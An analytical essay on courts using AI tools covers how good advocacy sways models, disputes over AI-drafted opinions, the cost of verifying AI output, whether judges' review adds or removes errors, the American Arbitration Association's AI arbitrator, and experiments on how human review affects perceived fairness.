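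Larger models were somewhat harder to persuade, but still responded strongly to the quality of the arguments. Some smaller models were also hard to persuade, possibly because they couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

A person who reviews a finished draft can't see this influence. Suppose a bank has an excellent lawyer, a borrower has none, and the model's draft favors the bank. The reviewer compares the draft with both sides' papers and agrees with it, because the bank's arguments in those papers are stronger. To notice a problem, the reviewer would have to think of an argument that a good lawyer would have made for the borrower. This matters in many ordinary cases, because roughly three-quarters of US civil cases involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer.

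The study doesn't show that AI would make courts less fair. Good lawyers also sway human judges, and these percentages don't directly compare AI with human judges. The cases were also deliberately difficult, and advocacy should matter less when the law gives a clear answer. But a court that expects AI drafts to help people without lawyers should first test whether the drafts favor the side that has one. According to The Irish Times, Suttle and Lillis argue that this kind of test should be a standard part of evaluating any AI tool for legal decisions.

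All of these studies tested older models than the ones courts can use in December 2026. The Los Angeles assistant used GPT-4.1 and JudgeGPT used the GPT-4 family, both now several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer errors on the checklist and invent fewer citations. It is less clear that human review would improve, because reviewers tend to check less when a tool is usually right, and a model that writes better can make a mistaken draft more convincing. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing the most advanced models, which would at least let courts gather evidence before the models are out of date.

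### The dispute over AI-written opinions

Lawyers also disagree about whether it is wrong for a judge to publish an opinion that a model wrote, even if it contains no errors. On December 4, Lessig (2026), a US law professor, discussed the rise of such opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2*, which objects to shaming people for using AI. *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the core of his argument. Lessig argues that important people have always had staff to write for them, which everyone knows and ignores, and that ordinary people should have the same privilege. He says that if society is going to shame the relatively powerless for using AI, it should also shame the powerful for using staff.

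The argument fits judges well, because many already sign opinions that their clerks drafted. Anyone who accepts that practice can't consistently object to a model's draft only because the judge did not write it. Clerks, like models, can omit evidence or frame a case badly without the parties being able to see it.

Comparing a model's draft to a clerk's mainly helps answer a complaint about who gets credit for the writing, but the parties to a case have more at stake. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* responds to the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who asked how a judge who signs a clerk's draft differs from a professor who publishes AI-written scholarship. It replies that judges and professors have different norms of authorship. An opinion is an exercise of government power, and one judge signs it only by convention. On this view, who wrote the sentences matters less than whether the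 judges exercised that power themselves. A draft by a clerk or a model fails if the judge adopted the result without considering the case.

A judge who works with a clerk for a year learns what that clerk tends to overlook, and can ask why a piece of evidence is missing from a memo. The judge can ask a model the same question, but the answer may not reflect how the model produced the draft. Errors can also spread more widely with a model, because thousands of judges may use the same one, whereas different clerks make different mistakes. If the model tends to frame rent disputes in the landlord's favor, tenants in many courts could lose for the same reason without any single judge seeing the pattern.

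Another objection is that good judging requires qualities a model lacks. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Nathalie Smuha argues that nobody can tell whether AI improves judicial decisions without first defining a good one. Her own ideal draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge. By that standard, JudgeGPT's effect on the number of resolved cases is weak evidence of whether it helped judges to judge well.

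Re expects AI to make opinions easier to produce, so courts could give reasons in more cases and spread them more evenly. But he also expects opinions to become less deliberative. That would be a loss, because writing out the reasons for a decision is one way for a judge to discover that they are unsound. A judge who edits a finished draft may never make that discovery, especially in a hard case where the judge was unsure to begin with.

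Supporters of AI drafting reply that the realistic alternative is often an exhausted judge. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) presents AI drafting as help for judges and says the real concern is overworked courts and declining public confidence. Pakistan's backlog and the hurried reviews of debt cases in Los Angeles make this a serious argument. But judges who have no time to write their own opinions will also have little time to check a draft against the case file.

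## Whether careful review leaves the tool any purpose

A court may still save time with an AI tool when a judge reviews its output carefully, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. The court saves no time if the judge redoes all of the tool's work, but a partial check can still catch some errors. A court might also want a tool for reasons other than speed.

### When checking is quicker than deciding

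Let *t* be the time a judge takes to decide a case alone. With a tool, the judge spends time *r* reading the output, and then an average time *v* checking each of *k* claims in it. The tool saves time only if

*r* + *kv* < *t*

Suppose a clerk needs the date of a debtor's last payment, and finding it in a long file takes two minutes. A tool gives the date and links to the page it came from. The clerk reads the answer in 10 seconds and confirms it on the page in another 20. Because there is only one claim to check, the clerk can review it properly and still save a minute and a half.

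That check confirms that the page gives the date, but another page could give a different one. A clerk who wants to rule that out has to search the file, which again takes two minutes. The court therefore saves time only if it accepts the risk that the tool's search missed something.

Checking a draft ruling is harder. Suppose a judge needs two hours to read a case file and one hour to write the ruling. The tool's draft takes 15 minutes to read. It makes eight factual statements, which take three minutes each to check, and cites four cases, which take five minutes each. To find out whether the draft left out the losing side's best argument, the judge has to read the case file, which also serves to check the factual statements.

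| Way of working | Reading the file | Reading the draft | Checking claims | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 120 min | – | – | 60 min | 180 min |
| Judge checks only what the draft contains | – | 15 min | 44 min | – | 59 min |
| Judge also reads the file | 120 min | 15 min | 20 min | – | 155 min |

Checking only the draft's contents saves a judge about two hours, but also reading the file cuts the saving to 25 minutes. So about four-fifths of the apparent saving comes from not reading the file. The 25-minute saving also depends on the draft being usable. If the judge has to discard it and write a new ruling in more than about 40 percent of cases, the tool makes the work slower overall.

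A judge could instead decide first and consult the tool afterwards. That always takes longer than *t*, because the judge makes the whole decision and then also reads the output, so the tool is worth using only if it makes decisions more accurate or more consistent. If it added one minute to each of the 30,000 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court may receive in a year, the court would spend 500 extra hours of staff time. If the tool prevented 500 wrong judgments, that would be one hour for each, which seems worthwhile. But if a court bought the tool to clear a backlog, the extra work would make the backlog larger.

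The dilemma is therefore real for drafts but much weaker for checklists. In the Los Angeles trial, law students who reviewed the assistant's answers were faster and more accurate than those who worked alone.

### The verification-value paradox

The best-known version of the dilemma concerns lawyers. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that whenever AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output grows correspondingly, so its net value to lawyers will often be negligible. In a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he defines net value as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification. Verification includes checking that the output is complete and relevant as well as accurate.

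In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and gives two main reasons for it. The first is that AI models don't comprehend whether what they write is true. He cites a study in which tools made for law firms produced false information 17 to 33 percent of the time. The second is that users can't see how a model reached its answer. Since lawyers must stand by everything they produce, he concludes that they must verify AI output exhaustively.

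Above the Law gives the example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool does it and cites 25 cases, but the lawyer could then spend eight hours or more checking that each case exists and supports the point. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At 24 minutes per citation, checking would take the full ten hours and the tool would save no time. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in a minute or so, but may need half an hour to decide whether a long opinion supports an argument.

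The example leaves out that a careful lawyer working without AI would also have read those 25 cases. If the reading accounts for eight of the original ten hours, the tool can save only the two hours spent finding the cases. That is far less than the ten hours it seemed to save, but it isn't negligible.

The weakest part of the hypothesis is the word "correspondingly". The effort of checking depends on how many claims the output contains and how hard each is to confirm, not on how much time the tool saved. A tool that links each answer to a page makes both the work quicker and the checking easier. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the paradox, that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a great deal for core legal work.

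Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) gives a sharper reply. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI only changes where the checking happens, and that even a mediocre first draft saves meaningful time. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long verification takes. This criticism is fair, although the reply contains no measurements of its own and only cites a study of law firms.

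A lawyer with more than thirty years' experience answered in the comments that checking AI output is a different kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which rarely happens with a textbook citation. The commenter added that checking for what AI omits is as much of a burden as checking what it includes. This second point is the stronger one for courts, because software can detect a nonexistent case far more easily than a missing argument.

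Software could reduce the work of some checks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which the researchers had inserted citation errors. The best model had an F1 score of 68.8 percent, a measure that combines the share of errors a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the model would miss about three in ten errors, and about three in ten of its alarms would be false. All the systems struggled most with citations that misrepresent what a source says, which also take a person longest to check.

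*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter division of labor, in which a language model suggests an answer and a formal program accepts or rejects it, as proof checkers do in mathematics. For a rule like California's four-year limit on debt lawsuits, this could reduce the work of checking the legal step to almost nothing, though someone would still have to confirm the dates. But the paper acknowledges that legal questions often have competing interpretations, and a formal checker can't choose between them.

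Reviewers could also save time by knowing where a tool tends to fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer without such evidence must either verify everything or take a significant risk. Figures from the Los Angeles trial show that the assistant was least reliable about the date of the last payment, so a clerk with two minutes to spare should check that date. Such figures become outdated, however, because developers keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name.

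Even a perfect drafting tool can speed up a court only so much. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that judges still have to resolve disputes, so their speed limits the gains unless courts give up adequate oversight. They also expect opposing parties to use AI against each other, just as parties used digitization to overwhelm each other with documents. If cheaper drafting leads parties to file more, judges will have more to read. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts already face more filings and more citations in each one.

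### Whether people and AI do better together

A tool that doesn't save time might still be worth having if judges decide better with it. The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

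One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. People who are worse than the AI often can't, so they reject some of its right answers and accept some of its wrong ones.

These findings are partly out of date, because the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and tested much weaker AI than today's. Few resembled court work. Comparing a person using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is also a harder test than many courts need. Where the law requires a judge to decide, the court can't choose the AI alone, so the relevant question is whether the judge does better with the tool than without it.

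Later tests in legal settings are scarce. The Los Angeles students using the assistant did barely better than the assistant alone, and risk scores did not detectably reduce the judge's mistakes in Dane County. Neither result shows a person with a tool clearly outperforming both the person alone and the tool alone.

### When a judge's veto adds mistakes

The meta-analysis also supports the opposite objection to human review. If a tool decides better than the judge, letting the judge overrule it may make the results worse.

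Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its right outputs that they wrongly reject. Review reduces mistakes only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *fa*

Suppose reviewers correct 60 percent of wrong outputs and reject 3 percent of right ones, whatever the tool's accuracy. In 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the results are:

| Tool's accuracy | Tool's mistakes | Corrected by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Mistakes after review |
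|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 670 |
| 95% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| 98% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 |

Review prevents a third of the mistakes when the tool is 90 percent accurate, makes little difference at 95 percent, and nearly doubles the number of mistakes at 98 percent. This happens even though the reviewers are no worse, because a more accurate tool gives them fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly change.

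Real reviewers would probably trust a better tool more, so they would reject fewer right answers but also catch fewer wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that all reviewers are equally good. But in the mid-Atlantic bail study, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest appeared to beat it.

The objection depends on knowing that the tool is better, which is hard to establish in much of a judge's work. Two experiments have compared language models directly with judges, and both show that whether the tool appears better depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

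#### GPT-4o and the federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A war crimes tribunal had convicted a military leader from the former Yugoslavia of aiding atrocities. The issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent given to the judges supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

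When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40 percent of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to the model's decisions but did affect the judges', although none of them mentioned it in their reasons. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did, but the judges had only an hour.

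Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4o was the better judge, but it did not follow precedent strictly. The published figures imply that it still upheld about 76 percent of convictions when the precedent supported reversal, perhaps because its training data reflect how often appeals fail. Adherence to precedent is also a questionable benchmark here, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding, and a judge could lawfully depart from it. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge might also think that remorse is evidence of what the defendant had intended.

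Posner and Saran reject the idea that the model was the better judge, on the grounds that it decided much as law students did. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent in a short exercise and worse at almost everything else a judge does. The same could be true of the model, since the experiment shows only that it did well at one part of judging. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that an objective standard exists.

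They also reran the experiment 14 times with different settings, using GPT-4o and six other models. In 12 of the reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. On average, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points, while the difference for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, was about 59 points. GPT-4.1, the model in the Los Angeles assistant, tended to go against the precedent at one randomness setting and follow it at another.

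Some models that could read the whole file did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues for sympathy because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the details about the defendant's character were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

The models available in December 2026 are stronger than any of these. They may well apply precedent more reliably, but that wouldn't settle whether a judge who departs from it for a sympathetic defendant is making a mistake.

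#### The Haifa sentencing study

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, asked 123 retired judges to sentence defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers suggest that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

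A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the individual judges are, yet further from the correct sentence. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they are wrong to argue that the average is a conservative benchmark and that a model that beats the judges by that standard is closer to any plausible correct answer. Suppose half of the judges give 48 months and half give 72, so the average is 60 and every judge is 12 months from it. A model that always gives 66 months is 6 months from the average. If the correct sentence is 48 months, the model is always wrong by 18 months. Half of the judges are exactly right and half are wrong by 24 months, so their average error is 12 months.

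Using the average as the benchmark also assumes that judges as a group are neither too harsh nor too lenient. A model that copied their shared prejudices would score very well.

The study is better evidence about consistency, which matters in its own right. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get very different sentences because they came before different judges. A judge's veto brings back some of that variation. But if a consistent model is too harsh, it is too harsh for everyone, and without a veto nobody could correct it in a particular case. The study also used only two cases, so it can't show how models would respond to the unusual circumstances that most need a judge's discretion.

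The objection to the veto is therefore strongest where an auditor can establish the right answer, as with a checklist. A model may make better sentencing decisions than most judges, but a benchmark made from judges' own decisions can't prove it.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator puts the dilemma into practice, because the association promises both faster decisions and full human control. In Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, the association's chief technology officer describes the concept as being "to let the AI lead", with a human to "review and validate the AI's output". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the process:

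1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarizes these submissions, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI produces a summary of the whole case with a timeline and key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The AI summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits the result.
5. The AI analyzes those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
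6. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary, and issues.

The second and third steps partly address the problem of omissions. A tenant whose crucial text message is missing from a summary has a strong reason to notice, and can do so much faster than an arbitrator who has never seen the file. In the cost model, the parties check some of the *k* claims that the arbitrator would otherwise have to check. This works only if both sides read carefully and understand what matters, so it gives less protection to a party without a lawyer.

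The parties can't check the most important part of the AI's work, because they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. Only the arbitrator can notice if the draft gives too little weight to evidence that the summary mentions. The American Arbitration Association's fact sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) makes the arbitrator ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies. It doesn't say whether the arbitrator must read the original documents or form a view before seeing the draft.

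The tool is available only for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and to have the arbitrator decide on documents alone. These limits make review easier, since the arbitrator doesn't have to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by two construction lawyers, adds that such disputes are usually small and fairly standardized. The association trained the system on about 1,400 earlier cases of this kind, and the lawyers expect similar collections to be hard to find for other disputes.

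The association's figures for time saved don't agree with each other. On its own page, the association promises resolution 20 to 25 percent faster and costs 35 to 45 percent lower. But its estimate of 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* also reports, is a cut of 40 to 50 percent. The 2025 figures came from early testing, and the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

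None of these figures measures how long the arbitrator spends on review. A case can finish weeks earlier because the draft was ready sooner, even if the arbitrator reads every page, or because the arbitrator reads only the summaries. A client who wants to know which they are paying for would need to know how many hours the arbitrator spent on the original documents and how many on the AI's output.

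The association's fact sheet, product page and launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), also do not report how often arbitrators change draft awards. Since frequent agreement proves little by itself, a better test would be to give the same files to other arbitrators who never see the draft and compare their awards with those issued through the tool.

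The need for such evidence will grow if the tool spreads. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to extend it to areas such as consumer and employment law. Construction companies can weigh the risks of an AI-led process and decline it, but a consumer who accepts a long contract may not realize what they have agreed to. According to a lecture that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) published in August, it is essential to resist autonomous decisions by machines without the parties' "fully informed consent". The association would reply that a human decides every case, so the objection applies only if the arbitrator's review is a formality.

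Suttle reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in an award without obvious faults such as invented citations. Comparing the AI arbitrator's draft with the final award would at least show what the human arbitrator changed, but the losing party doesn't get to see the draft.

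## How much human review people need to see a decision as fair

Courts need people to accept decisions even when they lose. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites decades of psychological research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Litigants who think a court treated them fairly are also more likely to recognize its authority and accept the result. An AI tool could therefore improve a court's decisions but make people less willing to cooperate if they see the process as unfair.

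Perceived procedural fairness, or how fair a procedure seems to people, can differ from how fair the procedure is. A tenant may lose because the judge relied on a summary that left out her best evidence, yet feel fairly treated because the judge was polite and gave clear reasons. Another tenant may resent a correct ruling because a computer produced it.

### The human-AI fairness gap

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 US adults, sampled to match the national population, to read a story about a 25-year-old man. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after the police found marijuana in his car, or a short sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. Some participants read that a human had made the decision and others that an algorithm had, and the stories presented both as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the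 procedure from 1 to 7.

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. In a second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, it scored 0.58 points lower. The researchers call this difference the human-AI fairness gap.

The gap in ratings between humans and algorithms was about as large for a camera refund as for a prison sentence, which is surprising if people mainly want a human to make the weightiest decisions. The type of case affected ratings much more than the type of judge. Based on the published estimates, the average rating was about 3.6 for a human arbitrator deciding on the refund and about 4.4 for an algorithm choosing the prison sentence. The researchers suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration. If so, this would lower ratings of an AI arbitrator regardless of how people view AI.

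Fairness ratings were higher when John got a hearing and when the decision was understandable. In the stories where an algorithm decided, a hearing meant that John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An understandable decision followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace, while the other decisions were too complex to explain simply. In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30.

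These features helped the human judge about as much as they helped the algorithm, so the gap remained when both had them. It closed only when an algorithm with both features was compared with a human with neither. Together the two features added about 0.58 points, almost exactly the size of the gap.

Some courts could face a similar choice, even though the comparison sounds rigged. In the Utah bail trial, for example, judges made their first decision from an online file, without hearing from the defendant. Software might be able to offer everyone a hearing more cheaply than judges could. The participants' ratings can't show whether a hearing before software is worth anything.

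The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. The sense that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and his chance to voice his arguments for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap may shrink as people come to see AI as accurate.

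### Human involvement in government agencies

Neither experiment included a human who reviews an algorithm's output. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested such review in three settings outside the courts. They recruited 1,598 US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who read about the police deciding where to patrol, a school board choosing students, and an immigration officer deciding where to place refugees. Each participant saw only one of four procedures in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

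| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and the human always does a separate analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and the human only sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Only high involvement, in which the official analyzed every case, scored higher than a human working alone. Participants preferred it largely because they expected it to be more accurate, though it saves the official no time.

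People rated low human involvement about as fair as a human deciding alone, even though the official usually relied on the algorithm without analyzing the case. All four procedures scored above the middle of the fairness scale, so people did not find even the algorithm alone particularly unfair.

The results also raise doubts about the earlier explanation of the gap, because participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human even though they thought it was about as accurate. If people dislike automated decisions for reasons unrelated to accuracy, evidence that a tool is accurate may not change their minds.

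The gap also depends on who the human decision-maker is. In the policing story, a police officer scored no better than the algorithm. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a loss of trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite a survey in which students rated an admissions algorithm fairer than a human committee.

### The 2026 study of courts

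The main evidence on human review in courts comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. The researchers call this last option a hybrid procedure.

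Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which had more than 4,800 observations. In both the human and the hybrid court, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly. Unaided judges can also be hasty, and comparing a careful human court with a careless hybrid one would have confused the effect of the algorithm with that of carelessness.

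Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human judge. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal.

A small gap in ratings may remain even though it was described as "eliminated". If the 4,800 observations were split evenly among the five versions of the court, and ratings varied as much as they did in the 2022 bail experiment, a comparison of two versions would have a margin of error of about 0.16 points. The experiment would then almost certainly detect a gap of half a point, but it could miss one of a tenth of a point.

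The hybrid closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller gap between human and algorithmic courts than white participants did. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less see less harm to fairness when an algorithm replaces a judge, and less improvement when a judge checks its work. The policing results only partly fit this explanation. Replacing a police officer with an algorithm barely changed ratings, but having an officer analyze every case alongside the algorithm raised them by half a point. The explanation is a guess, and political views and race may each play a part.

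A court that looked only at average ratings would miss this difference. It might conclude that a brief review had reassured the public, even though the review had done less to reassure some of the people with the most reason to worry about how the tool treats them.

A smaller experiment had similar results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated hybrid decisions about as fair as human ones, and AI decisions as significantly less fair. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between hybrid and human judges.

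### Why the studies differ on how much involvement counts

The 2023 and 2026 studies both suggest that a little human involvement can largely make up for using an algorithm, though they seem to disagree because high involvement raised ratings in the first and brief review was enough in the second. In the 2023 study, an algorithm alone scored 0.25 points below a human alone. Low human involvement closed 0.20 points of that gap, or about 80 percent, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

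The studies differ on whether more human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. In the agency study, high involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement. In the court study, Chen and colleagues found that people's views of fairness did not depend on how intensively the judge reviewed the case.

Differences in the studies' designs may explain this. "Low involvement" in the 2023 study meant that the official did no analysis in most cases, whereas the judge in the later study carried out a brief review. People may object to a human who usually does nothing but see little difference between a quick review and a careful one. High involvement in the 2023 study meant a complete second analysis, which may be more than a thorough reading of the algorithm's output involves.

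The setting could matter too. People may assume that a judge who spends only a short time on a case still brings training and a duty to be impartial, but not assume this of a police officer. The school admissions results fit this explanation less well, because people there trusted the human board but rated low human involvement significantly below it. No experiment has compared judges with other officials using the same descriptions of review, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

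*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people saw an algorithmic process as fairer if they could contest its decisions, but which found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 study by Ric Simmons in which 600 people rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not a judge had used a computer program. This suggests that an algorithm does little damage to perceived fairness when a judge remains in charge, which is consistent with the 2026 findings. The study on contesting decisions is harder to reconcile with them.

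### Giving reasons

People who understand a decision may care less about who made it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters from public authorities. One turned down an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, one refused a child a daycare place, and one rejected an application for a master's degree. Each letter either had a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

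Some of the letters gave no explanation, and some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. Others stated the general rule, and the most detailed also applied it to the person's case, for example by explaining that the daycare centers the mother had chosen were full.

On a seven-point fairness scale, automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower than human ones when neither came with individual reasons, and about 0.2 points lower when both did. Individual reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but had a larger effect on automated ones. An automated decision that explained what had caused the result scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no explanation.

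This differs from the 2022 finding that understandable decisions helped human and algorithmic decision-makers equally, but the two studies tested different things. Participants in the 2022 study read that someone could in principle retrace the decision, while those in the German study read an actual explanation.

The sentence about applicable regulations is more worrying because it raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with no explanation. It gave the applicant no information, since every public decision is supposed to follow the regulations. When a human decided university admissions, participants rated decisions with this sentence about as fair as decisions with a full individual explanation.

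Henning and Langenbach did not test a human reviewer, so their study can't show whether explanations would work as well as human review, or whether combining them would work better than either alone. It does suggest that good explanations could make people more willing to accept a court's decisions, even where judges have little time. A language model can easily write such explanations, but a fluent explanation written after the decision may not give the real grounds for it. If it doesn't, it won't help a losing party find a mistake.

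### Human-washing

The 2026 researchers warn that their results increase the risk of human-washing, in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed process look legitimate. If people are satisfied when a judge barely looks at an algorithm's recommendation, a court can win their acceptance without giving the judge enough time to find the algorithm's mistakes.

Careful review is expensive. If the Los Angeles court increased its review of default judgment requests from four minutes per request to ten, it would need up to 3,000 more hours of staff time a year (30,000 requests × 6 minutes). If those hours did not make the public see the process as fairer, a court with a tight budget would have little outside pressure to pay for them. Without that pressure, staff could cut the time spent on each case a little every year, even if nobody intended to deceive the public.

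People outside the court also can't see how carefully a judge reviewed a recommendation. News reports put pressure on courts when errors are easy to recognize, as in Quebec, where the courts restricted judges' use of AI after a newspaper reported on invented citations. But a judge who follows a misleading AI summary leaves no evidence like an invented citation. In Brazil, where few judges systematically disclose that they use AI, most losing parties would not know to ask how the judge reviewed its output.

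Other safeguards can be just as meaningless. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had already warned that a court could hold long hearings that never changed an algorithm's decision, or give reassuring but false explanations. The German participants' response to an empty sentence about regulations suggests that such measures could make people see a decision as fair.

This argument is weakened, however, by the fact that participants in the 2026 study learned whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, but not that a brief review misses, say, half of the tool's errors. The 2022 and 2023 studies both suggest to some extent that beliefs about accuracy affect how fair people think a process is, so knowing the error rate might change their judgments. An experiment could test this by telling some participants how often the reviewer catches mistakes. If they still rated careless review as fair, there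 would be much stronger reason to worry about human-washing.

Even then, the public could react to such figures only if courts collected and published them. A court that the public already trusts has little to gain from doing so and might lose that trust.

### When acceptance is a good reason for review

Courts can reasonably want people to accept their decisions. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that the difference between seeming fair and being fair "does not force the conclusion that litigant satisfaction is unimportant". Suppose independent audits confirm that a tool accurately calculates what debtors owe and treats groups equally. If debtors are more willing to pay when a person has looked at the result, a short human check does some good even if it never changes the amount.

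This defense of light review depends on the audits. If the decisions are often wrong, acceptance makes things worse, because people who think a process was fair have less reason to challenge it. Suppose a court wrongly rules against 100 people and 30 of them would appeal. If having a reviewer persuades ten of them to accept the decision, ten mistakes that a higher court might have corrected will stand. High public approval is therefore not evidence that a court's decisions are sound, since approval would be just as high if a brief review were missing serious errors.

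A court that says a judge "reviewed" a case when the judge only clicked a button misleads the parties, even if the result is right. The 2026 findings suggest that courts may not need to mislead anyone, because participants accepted a review that the researchers had described as brief. A court with an accurate tool could therefore disclose how much review it carries out and probably keep most people's confidence. If a court would be embarrassed to publish that information, it is probably relying on the review too much for appearances.

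### Readers of stories and people who lost

All of these studies asked people to read about someone else who might go to jail or lose a daycare place, so the readers had nothing at stake themselves. Someone a judge has just sent to jail has a much stronger reason to ask how long the judge spent on the file.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally. The answers were similar to those about using each procedure for the public in general. But imagining a decision about oneself is very different from living with one, and participants spent only about eight minutes on all three stories.

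Participants also don't always read closely. In the 2022 experiments, around a fifth of them could not correctly say afterwards whether John had received a hearing. Inattention would make any detail of the procedure seem less important than it is, so participants could appear less bothered by brief review than litigants would be. However, it doesn't explain why the mere presence of a human had such a clear effect.

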